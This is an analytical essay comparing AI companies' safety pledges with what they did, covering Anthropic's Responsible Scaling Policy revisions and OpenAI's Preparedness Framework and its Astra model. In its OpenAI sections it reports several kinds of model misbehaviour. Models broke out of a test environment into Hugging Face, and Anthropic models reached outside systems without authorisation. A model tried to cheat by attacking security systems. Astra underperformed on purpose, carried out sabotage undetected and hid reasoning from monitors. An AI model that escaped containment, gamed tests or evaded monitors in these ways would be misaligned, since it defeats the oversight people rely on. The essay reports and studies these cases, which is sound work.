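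Anthropic aimed for the alarm to go off at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 600 units, a test at 100 units would set off the alarm. A test at 99 units would not, but the next test would come at four times that, or 396 units, before the model became dangerous.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out treating a model as safer because other companies' models were just as dangerous. The policy allowed a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible.

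### What Anthropic carried out

Anthropic did much of what the policy required in its first year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in a review of that year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses created minimal risk at most. It disclosed them in October 2024 alongside version 2.0, which extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin.

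The larger test came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic said at the time that models near a threshold take longer to assess, and that acting early would simplify releases and give it practice. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

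This is the best evidence that the pledge predicted some of what Anthropic did. In 2023 Anthropic had said the ASL-3 requirements might start to matter in "the next year or two", and 20 months later it met a version of them, even though this put it at some disadvantage. Most of the evidence is Anthropic's own account, but the classifiers did affect customers by sometimes blocking harmless requests.

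### Requirements that moved as they came due

Anthropic also changed several requirements shortly before they would have applied. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in distinct levels. The same update added thresholds that would require more than ASL-3 protection, which partly fulfilled the promise.

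Anthropic came closest to breaking its pledge on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it. Under version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the standard covered theft by employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had or could request access to the systems that process model weights, so the standard no longer had to stop theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

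Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft by one of a few employees. This is a reasonable argument about risk, but Anthropic made it only about a week before it had to meet the standard.

Something similar happened in 2026 with the threshold for AI that can do AI research. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to develop a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the duty that came with it. Anthropic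 did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

### What version 3.0 removed

The terms on pausing changed as follows:

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | How rivals could change that |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" whenever safeguards fell behind | Only in an "extreme emergency" |
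| 2.0, October 2024 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same as 2.0, with a narrower security standard | Same as 2.0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations only | Rivals' progress and safeguards define both situations |

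Version 2.0 had already softened the rule by letting Anthropic use simpler interim measures if the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, provided they gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic expected stronger restrictions would "rarely be necessary".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its own promises include keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic moved security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model into its recommendations for the industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

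Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, in Appendix A, apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises a "significant effort", but not necessarily a delay, to match any better safeguard that a competitor uses at similar cost.

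These conditions don't cover the case that worries people most. If three companies are within a few months of each other and one is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful, so it hasn't promised to delay. Under its 2023 pledge, a careless competitor would have released Anthropic only in an extreme emergency.

### What version 3.0 added

In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". By 2 April 2026 it had met two of them, both modest. They were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention.

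Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months. These reports give its overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a major reason for going ahead is that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

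Later revisions tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated explicitly that Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances, and version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, Anthropic said it "would strongly consider pausing" even where Appendix A did not require it. But the same version narrowed access to the complete risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated AI research in both 3.1 and 3.4, and acknowledged that the threshold was hard to define precisely.

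### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so reaching one did not persuade others to act. Politics had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

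Anthropic also argued that if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Of the three reasons, the uncertainty of the tests is the weakest explanation for dropping the pledge. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It could follow that rule however unclear the tests were, as it did in May 2025. The burden of the higher safeguards is a better explanation. Anthropic expected its own rule to stop it for a long time while others continued, and it was no longer willing to accept that. It dropped the pledge before it had to, acknowledging in version 3.0 that the situation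 it describes, with one developer pausing while others race ahead unprotected, "has not yet arisen".

### Is withdrawing a pledge better than breaking it?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI at first criticised the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), they describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have left it behind its rivals. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to play down its own contribution to the risk. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly, explained why and added other measures, which was the option they preferred.

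Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. Leaving the pledge in place when nobody at the company intended to honour it would have misled everyone who relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is much more critical of Anthropic, agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that openly breaking the commitments was "higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

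But openness doesn't remove the temptation that Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to the risk from others, so it still gains from playing down its own share. However, it now has to make that argument in a risk report and get two bodies to approve it. Anthropic also had options between keeping the pledge and dropping it. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

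Anthropic keeps what it gained from the pledge even after withdrawing it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would hold the company to its commitments. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never change. Another employee, Drake Thomas, thinks version 3.0 is the better policy, but concedes that Anthropic had presented the earlier commitments as much firmer than they proved to be. He also says those commitments played some role in recruiting people worried about safety.

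So withdrawal was better than a secret breach for anyone forecasting what Anthropic will do next, because they knew to lower their estimate of how likely it is to pause. But it was worse for pledges in general, because if a company faces only a few weeks of criticism for abandoning one, people have less reason to believe the next. Habryka takes a similar position. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for the broken promise.

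Anthropic has reported no case of training a model past a threshold without the safeguards then required, so its pledge to pause was never tested. The pledge did not last, however, and how to score it depends on whether one counts that against Anthropic.

### What outside reviewers found

Risk reports and outside reviews were meant to replace part of what the pledge had provided, and by late 2026 there was some evidence of how well they worked. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea behind the 2023 policy, assessed that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

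METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

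The review counts in favour of version 3.0, because outsiders learned something unflattering from it that the pledge would not have revealed. But a poor review doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. METR's Chris Painter had warned about this in TIME when version 3.0 came out. He welcomed the new reports but feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually without any single moment raising an alarm.

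The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risks, was harsher. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, published soon after the rewrite, the center said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked robust commitments against releasing models they judged highly dangerous. On 18 November 2026 it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped pledge. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

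Anthropic's answer on the pledge is the argument it made in February that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful companies and that a pause needs to be collective. This answers the charge that the company abandoned caution for no reason. It answers the charge of racing less well, because a company that must stay near the front to do any good always has a reason not to slow down. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so the number of signatures shows wide distrust of Anthropic but not agreement on what it should have done. The statement is also compatible with Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index, since even the top score was low.

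### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's original promise was looser than Anthropic's. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or add other protective measures. In the February 2025 revision, a year before version 3.0, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

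In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the threshold could depend on what other companies' tools already made possible. Anthropic had ruled out a similar excuse in its 2023 footnote. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted Meta, too, among the companies that had weakened or abandoned their pledges.

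All of these companies eventually relaxed their terms, so a pledge to pause did little to distinguish them. Anthropic's retreat drew the most criticism, partly because its original promise was the clearest, whereas Google had promised much less.

### What a reader in 2023 should have forecast

A reader of version 1.0 could have forecast that Anthropic would build the ASL-3 safeguards, that the pledge would remain in place, and that Anthropic would pause. The text gave good grounds for the first forecast because ASL-3 was close, Anthropic had defined it in detail, and the company said it had already started on the security measures.

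The third forecast should have been low even for someone who trusted Anthropic, because a pause required several things to happen together. Suppose there was an 80% chance that a model would reach a threshold by 2026, a 50% chance that the safeguards would then be missing, a 50% chance that the pledge would still be in force, and a 70% chance that Anthropic would obey it. The chance of a pause would then be 14%. That is probably too high, because a company is most likely to rewrite a pledge when it can't build the safeguards. If the pledge had a 20% chance of surviving in that situation, the chance of a pause would fall to about 6%. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force Anthropic to pause, and by April 2026 the market's probability was near zero.

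It was harder to predict whether the pledge would survive. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, but Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to be incremental, and it described a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. A reader who took those statements literally would have been too confident that the pledge would last, and Anthropic's incentives were a better guide. Anthropic would give up little by keeping the pledge while its models were weak and a great deal once they were strong, which is the power shift that Patell and Guest describe. It would have been reasonable to give the pledge about even odds of surviving until 2026, and some critics predicted as early as 2024 that companies would drop such policies.

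The clearest warning in the wording came in October 2024, when Anthropic added the footnote on careless rivals to version 2.0. That was 16 months before it withdrew the pledge, early enough to help a forecaster. The next two versions kept the promise to pause and gave no further warning. But according to Thomas, staff could already read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, before either of those versions came out, so they knew more than outsiders who were reassured by the unchanged wording that year.

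## OpenAI's risk thresholds and the Astra model

Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it had to choose between pausing and going ahead with a model. OpenAI faced that choice in August 2026, when its tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might be good enough at hacking to trigger the strictest rule in its safety framework. OpenAI had rewritten that rule once, in April 2025, and the two versions implied different next steps.

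### The rules of 2023 and 2025

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. Each model would get two ratings per area, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below.

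OpenAI would get the second rating by running the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model that could break into well-defended systems without human help before safeguards were added was rated high. OpenAI could still release it if the safeguards reduced its usefulness to attackers to the medium level, where it might, for example, halve the time a skilled hacker needs for key tasks. Limiting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard.

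The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. The main rules changed as follows:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What blocks release | A rating above medium with safeguards on | High or Critical ability, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| What blocks further development | A rating above high with safeguards on | Critical ability, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
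| How OpenAI judges safeguards | It repeats the danger tests on the protected model | Its advisers weigh a report on each safeguard |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The same |
| What a careless rival changes | Nothing | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

OpenAI called its old way of judging safeguards "flawed". This was a fair criticism, because a model that refuses every test question looks harmless even if a jailbreak would make it answer. But the old method at least set a fixed threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a mirror site of the forum LessWrong, found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough under the new method. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models. It promised to "halt further development" until it had one, and said it expected to update the framework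 before any model reached that level.

Version 2 was stricter about cybersecurity in one respect that later mattered. In 2023 a model could qualify as critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", but in 2025 it was enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

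OpenAI also narrowed what the framework covered. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is either death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning.

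Under both versions, a Safety Advisory Group inside OpenAI recommends what to do. The chief executive appoints its members and can reject their advice or decide without them. OpenAI wrote in both versions that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". Outside checks became weaker in version 2. OpenAI had first promised safety drills at least once a year and independent audits of its test results. In version 2, it gave drills a lower priority and promised outside testing only where it thought a model warranted it and testers were available.

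The new competitor clause allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those Anthropic attached to its footnote on careless rivals, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them.

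OpenAI gave no notice of these changes in its earlier statements. Two months before version 2, its *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) repeated the 2023 limits on release and development.

### What version 2 guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what version 2 of the framework lets OpenAI do. It first compares the risks the framework prioritises with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from published research. It then classifies each rule for the chief executive, the advisory group and the board's safety committee by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action.

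They reached three main findings:

- Version 2 requests tests for some risks in three of the 24 categories, and demands none.
- It encourages OpenAI to release models with medium-level abilities to cause severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The most useful finding is that the chief executive, Sam Altman, can set the safeguards aside. The finding that the framework requires nothing is less specific to OpenAI, because Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the framework being "nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of any voluntary policy. The finding on medium-level models does not show that OpenAI loosened its rules, because the 2023 version also allowed their release. Coggins and colleagues also rely on a 2024 announcement to argue that Altman co-leads the board committee meant to supervise him. He left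 that committee in September 2024, so the conflict of interest is smaller than they suggest.

The study covers only OpenAI's framework and does not examine what the company did under it. A rule that guarantees nothing can still help forecasters predict what a company will do if the company usually follows it. Astra provided a chance to check whether OpenAI followed its framework.

### From the July incident to the September release

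In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI responded by stopping research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume as that work met new controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

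On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all work in which the model takes actions on its own.

OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also described a new monitoring system, in which automated detectors check every token (a small piece of text) that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30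 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser.

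OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At launch, most people could use it for defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but not for creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to its advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

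### What readers of each version would have expected

The 2023 framework contains a worked example close to what happened, in which staff forecast that a model will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until its safeguards can keep the risk at "high" or below, and an outside auditor confirms this before development brings the model to the critical level.

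| | A reader of the 2023 version | A reader of the 2025 version | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops, apart from safety work, until safeguards bring the risk down to high | Stops until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | Paused some training for two weeks and the largest run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued |
| Timing of safeguards | Ready before the model becomes critical | In place during development | Strengthened after tests showed that Astra might be Critical |
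| Release | Only at medium risk or below with safeguards on | Once OpenAI judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | 3 September, with advanced hacking abilities restricted |
| The framework itself | No expectation | Updated before any model becomes Critical | Not updated first |

Someone who had read only the 2023 version would have expected an earlier and more complete stop. An outside commentary on version 2, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, describes an even harsher response. It says that at the critical level a company should stop training, ideally return to an earlier copy of the model, and delete the current one if necessary.

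The 2025 version was a better guide to the outcome, mostly because it left so much to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI slowed down, strengthened its safeguards and restricted access. But it restarted its largest run before it had confirmed Astra's rating and without adding a Critical standard to the framework. The company could answer that it had set new security and safety requirements for that run, which the 2025 version arguably allows, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether those requirements amounted to the missing standard. OpenAI therefore partly kept its promise to halt, but did not update the framework as expected.

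Anyone who predicted from the competitor clause that OpenAI would soon relax its safeguards would have been wrong about Astra. In its August and September posts on the model, OpenAI did not cite a rival's conduct as a reason to lower those safeguards.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's slowdown began before the Critical finding, so the threshold does not explain all of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier that week that they were "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Altman nonetheless encouraged the view that the threshold caused the whole slowdown, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outpacing safety work.

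The Hugging Face incident better explains the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote in its 1 September post that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems, although in August, according to Fortune, it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, in its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

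The threshold's effect is clearest in the steps that applied only to Astra. The new rules already covered monitoring during training and testing, and when OpenAI made its finding on 7 August, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says that OpenAI imposed strict controls after the incident and added more after the finding. It says the framework required safeguards for Astra even for use inside the company.

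OpenAI might have taken even these steps without a written rule, since any company that found its model could break into well-defended systems would have reasons to be careful. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, its most capable hacking model, and released a safer version in June, months after withdrawing its general pledge to pause. Restricted access is therefore weak evidence that a promise to halt influenced a company's decision. The threshold did give OpenAI's staff a named level to test for and a reason to announce publicly that a model might have reached it.

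Staff pressure may have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without it. Several senior safety staff had recently left, but Freedman is an outsider, and OpenAI has not given staff pressure as a reason.

Government review probably mattered less. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release, so the company seems to have made those plans first. The federal review process was voluntary, and officials had not settled how long reviews would take or who would carry them out. However, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's office website. OpenAI may have wanted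 to look responsible before lawmakers acted and before it sold shares to the public.

### OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its new risk report. Axios described the contrast as something of a role reversal.

Anthropic's reputation rested on its founding as a company focused on safety, its 2023 pledge to pause, and warnings its leaders had repeated as recently as June. OpenAI had a reputation for moving faster, and people had new reasons to doubt its commitment. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its framework in July, although OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

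Under the rules in force that month, OpenAI still promised to halt development at the Critical level. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay covered only two narrow situations. A forecaster who compared the two companies' rules would have thought OpenAI more likely to announce a pause, while one who relied on reputation would probably have chosen Anthropic.

This is only one comparison, and the two companies were in different positions. OpenAI's models had just broken out of a test environment, and the company had found one that might be Critical under its own rules. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but during tests in which they had been given internet access by mistake. Anthropic said it was continuing because its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would require a pause.

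If Anthropic was right, the company that paused had simply been less prepared. METR's later review agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but doubted that Anthropic's safeguards were the main reason. The two companies' choices in August are a poor measure of which was safer, because a pause can reflect caution, earlier neglect, or both.

### Was the pause long enough?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a possible model for handling safety concerns. She argued that "pacing" AI development, the term OpenAI and its rivals had adopted, should mean that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. On this view, two weeks could be plenty if OpenAI fixed what was wrong.

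OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and the new monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise run or train models. Because OpenAI gave up time and resources, the slowdown is more informative than another statement of concern. However, OpenAI has not said how much it lost, and some of the work was an investment that would let it train stronger models later.

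Freedman thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment, which are both reasons for doubt. OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. In August, the company had published no measurable standard that would have let outsiders judge whether it was ready to restart its largest run.

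The safety results at release were mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks and tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. In a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

But monitoring had become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and could sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. Six days after release, it added a warning to the system card that an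 absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

These results make it harder to accept that OpenAI had found "enough time" in Toner's sense, because the company was relying on monitoring that it had just learned was less dependable. They don't show, however, that releasing Astra was a mistake.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the abilities of future models. Much of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. In a separate document on its legal duties, published only that May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

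OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before continuing it. It offered some initial guidelines and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained the company's current approach to testing, containing and monitoring models.

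Outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's precautions from these posts than from version 2, but OpenAI can change its practices without formally amending a rule. For anyone forecasting what OpenAI will do with its next Critical model, the rule in the latest published framework is still that the company must halt until it has specified a Critical standard, and the company decides whether it already has.

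## Withheld models, open weights and late safety reports

OpenAI's rules for Astra concerned one dangerous ability. Companies also make broader statements about their releases, saying that they don't want to speed up the AI race, that they will share their models openly, or that they will publish a safety report with each one.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not launch it until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published that month, Anthropic said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first and had begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

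CSET read Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, meant to avoid setting off a rush to release. Anthropic did lose revenue, since ChatGPT took most of the market in the meantime. But a signal's cost depends on what the sender expects to lose. Hardly anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it did.

Anthropic's public statements about the frontier committed it to less than many people remember. In the same essay, it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities, and argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models. It did not promise to keep its products behind those of its rivals.

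*Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's list of alleged broken promises, puts Anthropic's position more strongly than the essay does. It quotes Anthropic as saying that it "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities", and contrasts this with the company's claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The stronger understanding seems to come mostly from private conversations, including alleged assurances to investors and staff that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models.

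That understanding ended in March 2024, when Anthropic announced Claude 3 and said that Opus, the largest of the three models, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Its lead over GPT-4 was tiny on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (86.8% to 86.4%), and large on HumanEval, a programming test (84.9% to 67.0%). The GPT-4 scores were a year old, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version had done better. How far Claude 3 moved the frontier is therefore debatable, but Anthropic was plainly no longer waiting for others to catch up.

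Anthropic had broken no public promise, but anyone who treated its 2022 delay as evidence of a lasting policy would have wrongly predicted what the company did later. By 2024 it was selling access to Claude and had taken large investments from Amazon and Google, so holding back a leading model would have cost it far more than in 2022.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Two years later, Anthropic again withheld a model from the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage the company's own systems. On 7 April, Anthropic announced it would not make the model generally available, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

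Anthropic was more cautious here than its safety framework required. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and Anthropic judged under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. A forecaster who had read only the framework, which Anthropic had just rewritten, would have predicted an ordinary release.

Anthropic left open the possibility of releasing a similar model. In its April announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it gave no date but said its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed better safeguards for detecting and blocking dangerous outputs, which it planned to try on a less risky model.

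On 9 June, 63 days after its April announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. It offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company moved from treating all existing safeguards as insufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic kept to the letter of its April statement, because Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, but anyone who took the statement to mean a long period of restraint would have been wrong.

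#### Why withhold it?

The safety explanation has good support. The Future of Life Institute notes that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits, in some cases for under $50 a run. The June release also fits, because Anthropic blocked hacking in the public version and reserved the full abilities for defenders, as one would expect if it had been worried about misuse.

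Withholding the model also had commercial advantages. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through *Project Glasswing*, which had 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. A model described as too dangerous for ordinary customers, but already used by the world's largest technology companies, also gets a lot of free publicity. However, Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, which suggests that revenue was not its main concern.

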